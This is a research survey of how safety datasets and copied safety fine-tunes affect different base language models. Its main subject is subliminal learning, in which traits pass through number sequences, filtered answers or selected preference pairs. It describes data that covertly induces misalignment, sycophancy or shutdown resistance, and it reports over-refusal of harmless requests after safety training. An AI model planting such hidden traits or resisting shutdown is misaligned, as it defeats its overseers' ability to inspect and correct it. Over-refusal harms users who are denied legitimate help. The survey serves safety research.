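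Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo2-1B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations about being helpful and harmless, and separately on a general instruction dataset. With more pretraining, the Anthropic-HH model's win rate against the other model fell from 14% to 9%. The choice of dataset therefore made more difference to the later checkpoints. However, the comparisons judged chat quality, not safety.

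Sensitivity and elasticity both predict that a heavily pretrained model will lose its safety quickly under harmful training, so experiments that only measure this loss cannot separate the two explanations. They differ on the effect of the initial safety training, which should be larger if the model is more sensitive and smaller if it is more elastic. A better test would apply one safety dataset to successive checkpoints from the same pretraining run and measure both the initial gain in safety and how much of it survives later training.

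### One effect of size or several

Model size appears to affect whether a model learns anything from its training documents. For example, midtraining on the shipping charter changed the choices of the larger Gemma 3 models but not the one with 4 billion parameters. Size can also change how quickly a model learns a dataset, how far the new behaviour spreads and how quickly later training reverses it. These effects can work against each other, since a large model might learn more from a safety dataset but later training might also undo that learning faster.

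If a developer pretrains models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same corpus, the smaller one receives nearly nine times as many tokens per parameter. A difference in how the two respond to a safety dataset could come from their size or from the number of tokens per parameter. Size alone therefore does not reliably predict how a particular model will respond.

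## Data generated by one model and used to train another

Language models wrote most of the answers in public safety datasets such as BeaverTails, Aegis and SafeChain. In addition to their meaning, these answers may contain statistical traces of the model that wrote them. If those traces affect only some base models, the same dataset could affect two models differently for a reason that nobody could find by reading the data.

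### Number sequences from a model that loves owls

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can acquire another model's trait from outputs that never mention the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the usual experiment, which runs as follows:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt telling it to love owls.
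2. They ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They take a second copy of the model, the student, and use SFT to train it on the remaining prompts and replies, without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the teacher model receives the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 and continues with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. After training on thousands of such replies, the student model often names the owl.

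The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a strong preference for cats. Training only a very small set of added parameters produced a student that named the cat 87% of the time, while training all the parameters produced one that did so 3% of the time. More distinct examples also strengthened the effect, but repeating a small dataset did not have the same result.

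### Why shared initial weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved, roughly, that if a student starts with the weights (parameter values) the teacher had before it acquired the trait, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose that learning to love owls changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount δ. On an unrelated prompt, this changes the teacher's output scores by about Jδ, where J records how strongly each score depends on each parameter. A student with the same initial weights has the same J. If it takes one step of size η towards the teacher's scores, using squared error as the loss, its parameters change by ηJᵀJδ. The inner product of that change with δ is

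η · |Jδ|²

which is never negative. A student with other initial weights has a different J, so nothing guarantees the direction of its step. The argument covers only a small step, and it does not predict how much of the trait the student will acquire. It also leaves open whether traits can pass between unrelated models.

The link between owls and numbers could come from meaning or from an accident of one model's weights. If it comes from meaning, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives, and any model trained on text about cats could pick this up. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested this by adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, which should weaken meaningful links and create accidental ones. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in instruction-tuned Gemma 2B and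 1.3 times as strong in instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Accidental links therefore probably account for much of the effect, and an unrelated model would not share them.

### Varying one shared property at a time

Two copies of a model have the same initial weights, pretraining corpus, document order, size and architecture. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied these properties in small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, had it write number sequences, and trained students on those sequences. They trained control students on numbers from the same base model without the preference.

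The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column gives the median increase over the matching control in the runs where this happened.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median effect in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
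| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

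Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so transfer does not require a shared origin, but it is much stronger with one. In Pythia, changing only the order of the pretraining data cut the median effect from 35.3 points to 6.0, and changing the initial weights as well cut it to 0.8. The typical effect across all runs was even smaller, because four out of five runs in that last group did not beat every control.

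In OLMo, pairs that shared only the corpus did slightly better than pairs that shared only the initial weights. The Pythia effects may differ in size under ordinary fine-tuning, because the strongest transfer between different models often followed long training that had damaged the student's language ability.

Part of the signal is how often the teacher puts each number first in its replies. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones that preserved only these frequencies, the sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original same-model effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The rest presumably depends on how the numbers follow one another or relate to the prompt.

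A shared origin did not consistently strengthen the effect when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In this method, the student writes a passage and training moves its probabilities for every possible next token towards the teacher's. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher made from another model had more effect than one made from the student's own base model. Safety datasets usually contain only text, so the number-sequence results are a better guide to them.

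### Why transfer can be lopsided

Swapping teacher and student can greatly change how strong the effect is, even when both have the same size and architecture. In the experiments with probabilities, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

To find out why, Tang and colleagues took checkpoints from a single pretraining run and paired each one, as teacher, with each of the others as student. In the number experiments, a simple product described the results well:

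transfer ≈ teacher's factor × student's factor

With a correction for how close together the checkpoints were, this accounted for 90% to 97% of the variation in pairs left out of the fit. Both factors generally grew during pretraining, but at different times. One checkpoint of Pythia-160M was a better teacher than student, so its numbers affected later checkpoints more than they affected the checkpoint itself. A model's response to generated data can therefore depend on how far it has been pretrained, even when the data and the initial weights are the same.

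A weak response can also come from the fine-tuning method. Hu and colleagues found that two instruction-tuned Llama 3 models hardly changed after standard training on number sequences. When the researchers searched for the system prompt that made each dataset most probable, they still found prompts that named the animal, so the signal was in the data. The Llama models did acquire the preference when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the part of the model that converts tokens into vectors.

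Hadley and Gultepe got a very different result with Llama 3.1 8B, which Hu and colleagues also tested. After ordinary training of added parameters, the model named the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 replies and Hu and colleagues used 10,000, which may explain the difference because more distinct examples strengthen the effect. Neither result is enough on its own to judge how susceptible Llama models are.

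### A skill that passed to one family

Animal preferences are simple traits that a system prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a skill that prompts hardly improved, which was counting how often a letter appears in a list of words. They fine-tuned the released model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 39,600 counting problems to create a teacher, then had the teacher answer 11,000 everyday instructions. They removed instructions and answers containing words related to counting letters or spelling.

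A Qwen student trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on the counting test. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. When training updated only the attention layers in both teacher and student, the student scored 59.8%.

Training on the Qwen teacher's answers had no apparent effect on a student from another family. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B scored 9.5% after this training, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training on counting problems raised its score to 80.9%. The same answers therefore improved one student but not the other, which is a clear interaction between the dataset and the base model. However, this result comes from a single pair of families in one direction, and the results with Pythia and OLMo suggest that a weak effect might appear under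 other settings.

### Traits that cross between families

Ordinary text can carry more meaning than lists of numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary answers written by one model could shift the attitudes of student models from several other families, even after explicit references to the subject were filtered out. The size of the shift varied between students. Feng and colleagues think such transfer may depend on faint traces of meaning, which people and models can often detect by reading the data. An attitude could leave such traces in everyday answers more easily than a skill like counting letters, which would explain why Nemotron learned nothing.

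A dataset can carry a trait even if no biased model wrote any of it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with existing preference pairs and a system prompt s that describes a trait, such as always answering in Spanish. For each pair, with preferred answer r⁺ and rejected answer r⁻, they calculate

w = [log p(r⁺ | s) − log p(r⁻ | s)] − [log p(r⁺) − log p(r⁻)]

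where every probability also depends on the user's prompt. The score is positive if the system prompt makes the model favour the preferred answer more than it otherwise would. Suppose the preferred answer is 2 times as probable as the rejected one without the system prompt and 2.2 times as probable with it. Then w is log 1.1, or about 0.1. Aden-Ali and colleagues keep the pairs with the highest scores and train a student on them without the system prompt. The student answers in Spanish although the pairs contain none.

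Each pair is only weakly connected with the trait, but many weak pushes in the same direction add up, while unrelated ones partly cancel. In an invented example, each pair pushes a model 0.01 units towards the trait and 1 unit forwards or backwards at random along an unrelated line. After 100 pairs, the model has moved 1 unit towards the trait and typically about 10 units along the unrelated line. After 25,000 pairs, it has moved 250 units towards the trait and typically about 158 along the unrelated line.

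These effects also occur in models other than the one that scored the pairs. In lecture notes on this work, Syla and Li (2026) explain this by assuming that different models represent a prompt and its answer in roughly the same way, so a pair that points towards a trait in one model would also point towards it in others. Hu and colleagues tested for this transfer by using the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-1B to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from a public preference dataset, once for sycophancy and once for misalignment. DPO on these pairs strengthened the intended trait in OLMo-2-1B and in four other tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, compared with DPO on randomly chosen pairs.

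The widest comparison between families comes from Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They searched automatically for small datasets that resemble ordinary instruction data but cause an unrelated behaviour, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown, and found 6,575 that worked on Qwen3-1.7B. They then trained three larger Qwen3 models and two Llama 3.2 models on each dataset, and 72% of the datasets produced the behaviour in all five. Model family was a poor predictor of whether a dataset would work, since more than 90% worked on the Llama models but only 82% worked on Qwen3-14B, which is in the same family as Qwen3-1.7B.

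Effects that were harder to predict from the data were also less likely to appear in all five models. Three AI auditors read examples from each dataset and guessed which behaviour it would cause. Of the datasets they guessed correctly, 84% worked on all five models, compared with 53% of those every auditor got wrong. This is consistent with readable meaning transferring between models more easily than hidden statistical patterns do. However, Ye and colleagues counted any statistically significant increase as a success. A dataset could have ten times as strong an effect on one model as on another and still count as working on both, so the 72% figure does not rule out large differences between models.

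### Model-written safety answers

A safety dataset could contain only safe answers and still pass on unsafe behaviour from the model that wrote them. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an unsafe teacher answered questions about laboratory safety and filtering removed its unsafe answers. A student trained on the rest gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions with text and images, compared with 20.3% for the untuned model and 18.3% for a student trained on safe answers from a regular teacher. The experiment compared teachers, so it does not show whether students from other model families would respond the same way. Askin and colleagues report a similar pattern in their transfer experiments, where the teacher determined the direction of the change and the data determined its size.

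Subliminal learning is nevertheless an unlikely explanation for the opposite effects of Aegis and BeaverTails in the GR-SAP experiment. Fang and colleagues trained whole models and used few safety records, which should both weaken hidden transfer. Also, if the newer Mistral model had picked up the compliant habits of Mistral-7B-v0.1, which generated many of the Aegis answers, it should have become less safe, but it became much safer. The visible content of the answers, especially the added refusals, must have mattered much more. Subliminal learning is also a poor explanation for SafeChain's effects, because the R1-Distill models that SafeChain helped started from the weights of Qwen and Llama models, not from those of DeepSeek-R1, which generated the dataset.

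A model that judges answers can also pass on a trait, even when the student writes every answer. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a judge with a favourite animal compared number sequences from a neutral student, and its choices passed the preference on to the student. Both models were Qwen 2.5 7B. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to judges that favour rude, harsh or persuasive answers and score a student's strings of numbers or syllables. Of 12 cases, seven showed clear transfer at some point in training, and three, all with Llama, never showed any. At the end of training, four students had moved towards the judge's preference and two had moved away from it. A pre-training check of how well the judge's scores matched the student's own preferences separated the three cases with no transfer from the rest. Developers could use a similar check on safety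 labels, although these tests used meaningless strings.

Hidden transfer should be strongest when a safety dataset is written by models closely related to the student, or by the student itself under an instruction to refuse. In these cases it could even be useful, if the student picks up a general caution that extends beyond the dataset's prompts. Developers rarely look for it. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of students trained on a teacher's outputs check whether they kept the teacher's abilities, but not whether they also took on its safety traits.

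None of these experiments trained students from several model families on one model-written safety dataset and separated the dataset's hidden effect from the effect of its visible content. To do so, one model could answer the same prompts twice, once normally and once under an instruction to be reckless, with only the safe answers kept. The two sets would be about equally familiar to any given student, so if the reckless set made only students from the writer's family less safe, the cause would be hidden transfer through a shared origin. Comparing a model's own refusals with another model's would not separate the two effects, because a model's own refusals also have lower perplexity for it.

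## Copying a safety fine-tune from one model to another

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, and a developer can add the same change to a second model instead of training that model on the same data. This takes less compute than training. It might also avoid the problem that base models respond differently to the same safety dataset.

### The arithmetic

The calculation is

new model = target + s · (tuned source − untuned source)

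The part in brackets is the weight difference, and the scale s controls the size of the copied change. Suppose the source model has only two parameters, which fine-tuning moves from (2.0, 5.0) to (2.3, 4.9). The weight difference is (0.3, −0.1). Adding s times this difference to a target model with parameters (2.1, 5.2) gives (2.4, 5.1) when s is 1 and (2.25, 5.15) when s is 0.5.

The addition matches parameters by position, so the two models must have the same shape. Most parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model would have no counterpart in an 8-billion-parameter one.

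Parameters in the same position can still have different functions in different models. A second target could compute exactly what the first one does but have its two parameters in the opposite order, at (5.2, 2.1). The equivalent change would then be (−0.1, 0.3), but copying adds (0.3, −0.1) and moves both parameters the wrong way. When two models are pretrained from different random weights, nothing makes parameters in the same position have the same function. They are more likely to match in models that share an origin, which is why Baines and colleagues could add a base model's midtraining to its own tuned version.

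For a small change, copying a weight difference Δ alters the probability u of an unsafe answer by roughly

s · (∇u · Δ)

When a developer trains the target directly, both gradients in the corresponding formula come from the target, whereas copying takes Δ from the source and only ∇u from the target. The probability that the target assigns to the approved answers then no longer matters, but the result still depends on the target through ∇u.

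### Instruction tuning moved between versions of Llama

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) moved Meta's instruction tuning between the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1, applying it to the base model in each case. The table gives percentage scores on tests of mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and following instructions (IFEval).

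| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base + change from 3.1 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + change from 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

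Both base models learned to follow instructions without being trained themselves. On MATH, each scored closer to the tuned model that supplied the change than to its own tuned version. The two base models started with similar scores, so the choice of fine-tuning affected the final scores more than the choice of base model.

A copied change can also fail to improve the target model. Lin and colleagues tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on three languages and added each resulting weight change to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Llama 3.1's scores on a multilingual knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy, but fell from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala, where it was already better than the tuned Llama 3.0.

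None of these tests measures safety. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as a required format, and a model can do that while helping with a harmful request. Lin and colleagues also copied OLMo 2's fine-tuning to earlier checkpoints of the same model. That fine-tuning used the safety records that Fang and colleagues reused in GR-SAP, so the tendency to refuse may well have transferred too, but Lin and colleagues did not test for it.

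### One weight difference in several checkpoints

In a more controlled experiment, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B and trained each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. They then added the resulting change in each checkpoint's weights to the other four checkpoints. The table gives GSM8K scores, with a column for each target checkpoint.

| Source of the change | Early pretraining | Mid-pretraining | End of pretraining | Halfway through midtraining | End of midtraining |
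|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Early pretraining | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Mid-pretraining | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| End of pretraining | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Halfway through midtraining | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| End of midtraining | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Target's own training | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

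The fine-tuning change copied from the mid-pretraining model raised the score by 15.4 points in the model at the end of pretraining but lowered it by 48.2 points in the model at the end of midtraining. These two models have the same architecture, initial weights and much of the same training, so a shared origin does not ensure that a copied fine-tune will have the same effect.

Based on which copies worked, Lin and colleagues conclude that copying works best between models that are close in parameter space and joined by a straight path along which performance stays good. Closeness cannot be the whole explanation, because the distance between two models is the same in both directions, yet the change from the end of pretraining helped the checkpoint halfway through midtraining, while the reverse copy did slight harm. They also suggest that stronger models make better use of a copied change,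 which fits this asymmetry but not the large losses in the two strongest checkpoints.

### Copying only the safety part

Copying a whole fine-tune would overwrite some of what a specialised model has learned. To avoid this, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, isolate the weight differences related to safety. They take a safety-trained model with the same architecture as the target, weaken its safety through further training, and subtract the weakened model's weights from the safety-trained model's weights. They constrain the further training so that the result reflects as little besides safety as possible.

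They then fit the difference to each target. If Δ is the safety difference and T is the change that task training made to the target, the scale is

s = 0.1 · ‖T‖ / ‖Δ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a change. The safety change is thus a tenth as large as the task change, and they reduce it further in layers where the two overlap most.

Wu and colleagues applied this method to five public models that others had fine-tuned for coding, mathematics or medicine. The table compares the version that edits only attention layers with RESTA, an earlier method that adds a safety difference without these adjustments. Task scores are percentages of correct answers.

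| Target | Harmful score before | EnchTable | RESTA | Task score before | EnchTable | RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-LLaMA3-8B | 80.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 67.4 | 63.2 | 61.6 |
| MAmmoTH2-8B-Plus (Llama 3) | 47.1 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 59.7 | 57.8 | 44.3 |
| BioMedical-Llama3-8B | 10.9 | 0.3 | 23.5 | 73.7 | 70.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 68.3 | 72.6 | 66.2 |
| OpenHermes2.5-Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 15.0 | 64.5 | 40.6 | 43.6 | 40.6 |

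The harmful scores in the medical row are averages recalculated from the scores on the four test sets, because two of the published averages (8.3 and 23.3) do not match those scores.

EnchTable made all five models safer. It lowered the Llama models' task scores by up to 4 points and didn't lower the other two models' scores. RESTA worked well on the Qwen model and two of the Llama models, but it made the medical Llama model less safe and barely changed the Mistral one. Other methods of merging weights failed on different models. TSVM, for example, lowered the coding Llama model's harmful score to 1.4, but it destroyed the Qwen model's ability to write code and raised its harmful score to 76.2.

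The result depends heavily on the scale of the safety difference. When Wu and colleagues added the unscaled difference to the coding Llama model, the harmful score stayed at 80.6 and the coding score did not change, presumably because the difference was too small. Too large a scale made the model less safe again. EnchTable also needs a separate safety difference for each architecture, so it does not transfer safety from Llama to Qwen.

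### A safety direction exchanged between two Qwen models

A safety direction is much smaller than a weight difference. Like Du and colleagues' refusal direction, it is the difference in average activity between harmful and harmless prompts. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, build this direction into a model's weights. They change each matrix W that writes to the model's main stream of activity to

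W + α · ŝ · w̄ᵀ

where ŝ is the direction scaled to length 1, w̄ is the average of W's rows and α sets the strength. For an input x, the output moves by α(w̄ · x) along ŝ.

Moving a direction between models requires only that their activations have the same number of dimensions. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B and 32B meet this condition, so Abu Shairah and colleagues tried each model with its own direction and then with the other's. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded in three tests.

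| Model edited | Direction from | DAN | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | No edit | 32.3 | 7.2 | 81.2 |
| 14B | 14B | 5.0 | 1.6 | 43.9 |
| 14B | 32B | 5.0 | 0.9 | 34.5 |
| 32B | No edit | 42.0 | 18.4 | 83.3 |
| 32B | 32B | 21.7 | 12.2 | 72.6 |
| 32B | 14B | 28.7 | 12.5 | 76.9 |

The larger model's direction worked at least as well on the smaller model as the smaller model's own direction, and clearly better on WildJailbreak. The smaller model's direction helped the larger model, but less than the larger model's own direction did. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned a more distinct representation of safety.

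However, the target model made more difference than the source model. On WildJailbreak, the 32B model's direction lowered the attack success rate by 46.7 points in the 14B model but by only 10.7 points in the 32B model. Within the same target model, switching to the other model's direction changed the result by less than 10 points. Some of the gap between targets could come from how strongly the edit acted on each model. Testing a random direction as a control would also show how much of the benefit depends on the particular direction used.

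The borrowed direction lowered the 14B model's score by at most 2.1 points on any of six general tests, and the 32B model's by at most 0.3. Those tests did not measure whether the edited models refused harmless requests more often.

The method's effect also depends on the source of the direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried it on Dolphin models, which their developers had tuned to ignore safety. A direction taken from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen version lowered that model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 50.0% to 33.6%. The rate rose to 86.0% when the researchers measured the direction while instructing the model to refuse, and the benefit remained after they removed the instruction.

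### One direction for many fine-tuned models

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested whether one direction could serve a whole family. They took it from an instruction-tuned model and applied it to public models derived from the same base. Their change to each matrix is

λ · v · (vᵀW)

where v is the direction with length 1. This multiplies whatever the matrix already writes along v by 1 + λ. With λ at 0.2, an output of 0.5 along the direction becomes 0.6, but an output of 0 stays at 0. The edit can strengthen a weakened signal but cannot restore one that fine-tuning has removed.

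The table shows average changes in points, on scales where higher is better. Han and Takahashi used a λ of 0.2 for the two smaller families and 0.4 for the two larger ones.

| Family | Models | Safety | Refusing cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
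| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

These averages combine gains and losses within the same family. Averaged over the four measures, one Llama-3.2-1B derivative gained 6.5 points while three others lost between 1.1 and 2.0 points. Similarity to the source did not predict which models would benefit. The derivative that gained 6.5 points had a refusal direction quite unlike the source's, while a Qwen derivative whose direction was nearly identical to its source's gained 0.1 points.

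The results also depended on which prompts were used to find the direction. For Vikhr-Instruct, one of the three models whose scores fell, replacing the harmless prompts with ordinary instructions turned an average loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. All these figures are rough, because all three automatic judges agreed on only 22.4% of answers, and relying on a single judge could reverse the sign of the safety change.

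### The same data, different refusal circuits

Moving safety between model families is harder, and one reason may be that each family implements refusal differently. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with matched settings on 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. They then looked for each model's refusal circuit, the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that cause it to refuse. To test each component, they replaced its activity on one prompt with its activity on a contrasting prompt and measured the effect on refusal.

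| Base model | Successful attacks, before and after SFT | Harmless requests refused, before and after SFT | Main components after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5% → 34.3% | 6.0% → 59.6% | One attention head, which suppresses refusal |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1% → 31.0% | 0.4% → 36.0% | Many components with similar effects |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% → 7.4% | 17.2% → 62.4% | Late feed-forward blocks, which promote refusal |

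The dataset changed behaviour in the same direction in all three models, but the circuits that produced it differed. An edit to Llama's attention head would therefore probably do little in Qwen, where attention heads have only minor effects on refusal. The circuit also depends on the training method. When Nguyen and colleagues added written reasoning to the approved answers, a feed-forward block became the most important component in Llama.

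Adding even a model's own refusal direction to its activity can make the model less accurate. In the Llama model after SFT, this cut accuracy on a set of knowledge questions from 35.5% to 16.5%, and doubling the strength cut it to zero. The equivalent Gemma model's accuracy stayed between 53% and 55% at every strength tested. Nguyen and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to an overlap between the activity it uses for safety and the activity it uses for recalling facts.

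The evidence for this explanation of failed transfer is indirect. Nguyen and colleagues did not copy anything between models, and a circuit shows which components affect refusal, not which parameters fine-tuning changed. The ranking of Gemma's components also varied considerably when they resampled the prompts. Han and Takahashi cite earlier work that moved steering directions between model families by learning a mapping from one model's activity to the other's. This suggests that transfer fails partly because a change must first be mapped into the other model's representations.

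### Where the dependence goes

The effect of a copied fine-tune still depends on the models involved, through how the source responds to the dataset, rather than how the target would, and how the target's parameters or activity correspond to the source's. In the OLMo 2 experiment, this made the outcome less predictable. Direct training on the mathematics examples improved every checkpoint by at least 10 points, whereas the effects of copying ranged from a gain of 15.4 points to a loss of 48.2.

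Further training can repair a bad copy. The OLMo 2 checkpoint that fell to 17.3% rose to 78.7% after Lin and colleagues trained it on the mathematics examples, slightly above the 75.5% from direct training alone. A developer could try the same with safety data, but the result would still depend on how the target model responds to the dataset.

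## How safety datasets are reused across open-weight models

People who fine-tune open-weight models usually don't have the original safety data, so they have applied a few public datasets to models quite different from the ones first used to generate or test those datasets.

### Families of derived models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They found 191,072 recorded links between fine-tuned models and the parent models they came from. In about 21% of these links, the parent was itself a fine-tuned model. Some lineages were nearly 40 generations deep when other changes, such as merging or compressing models, are counted too. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations.

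Many of these models do not generate text. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) counted 22,928 fine-tuning links with a text-generating parent in the same July 2025 snapshot. New links of this kind rose from 1,061 in November 2024 to 4,091 in April 2025. Both counts miss any model whose developer did not record its parent.

People also use derived models heavily. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,875 popular models that accounted for about half of all Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Models made by supervised fine-tuning of another model received 21% of the downloads, and models made by continued pretraining received 16%. These figures also include image and speech models.

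When a safety dataset is applied late in a model's lineage, several developers may already have tuned the model. Huang and colleagues found that earlier safety training can affect how a model responds even when it no longer affects the safety score. The model card, which describes how a model was made and what it is for, is often little help in tracing this history. Laufer and colleagues found no card for about a third of models. When both a derived model and its parent had cards, the derived model's was about half as long on average. About 30% of derived models had cards with wording that suggests software wrote at least part of them.

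### Why the original safety data are rarely available

Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with documented, public training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 and earlier to 39.8% in 2025, when 43.1% of downloads went to models with no information about their training data.

For a derived model, the 39.8% figure is based only on the data used in the derivation. A model fine-tuned on a public dataset therefore counts as open even if its parent's developer published no data, so the figure probably overstates how often someone could recover all the earlier safety data. But a model whose developer published only the safety data would not count as open, because the definition requires all the main datasets to be public.

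*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports that safety data were closed for all frontier models, including those with open weights. Two years later, Fang and colleagues could obtain the original safety data for only one of the four models in their GR-SAP experiment, OLMo2. Commercial value may be one reason, as Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers have more incentive to restrict access as models become larger and more valuable.

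Public datasets can be hard to trace too. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes the datasets used after pretraining as a dense web, with little built from scratch. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) found recorded links to related collections for only 68 of 2,406 datasets. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) began to map these relationships from 83 datasets for mathematics, code, science and general use, but had no safety category. If two safety datasets share a source, a developer who trains on one and tests on the other may overestimate how safe the model is.

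### HH-RLHF

Anthropic released HH-RLHF, also called Anthropic-HH, in 2022. It contains conversations between crowdworkers and a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, according to Hugging Face's *Awesome RLHF*. In the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and then marked the more harmful of two responses, and the other was recorded as preferred.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 200 models in Hugging Face's listing that had been trained on HH-RLHF by November 2024. The count misses some models because the listing relies on metadata, which doesn't always record a model's training datasets (*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, 2026). It may also include models whose developers had no interest in safety. In *Olmo HH Helpful*, Hugging Face user xiaoqingsun004 describes taking an Olmo 3 model that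 had already been through SFT and training it on only the helpfulness conversations from HH-RLHF. Of 100 prominent papers that cite the work behind HH-RLHF, fewer than half were about safety.

Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the preferred answers in the harmlessness part. Only 11.8% refused appropriately or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. A model trained on this last group with DPO can still learn from the comparison, whereas SFT on the preferred answers teaches it to reproduce harmful ones.

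They also trained three older base models on HH-RLHF, using SFT and then DPO. They chose models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute any refusals to the dataset. For comparison, they trained copies on only the helpfulness part of the dataset. The table gives the percentage of XSTest requests that each model refused.

| Base model | Unsafe requests: helpfulness part | Unsafe requests: full dataset | Safe requests: helpfulness part | Safe requests: full dataset |
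|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.08 | 61.24 | 0.10 | 33.74 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.40 | 44.24 | 0.08 | 16.00 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.98 | 62.54 | 0.13 | 25.95 |

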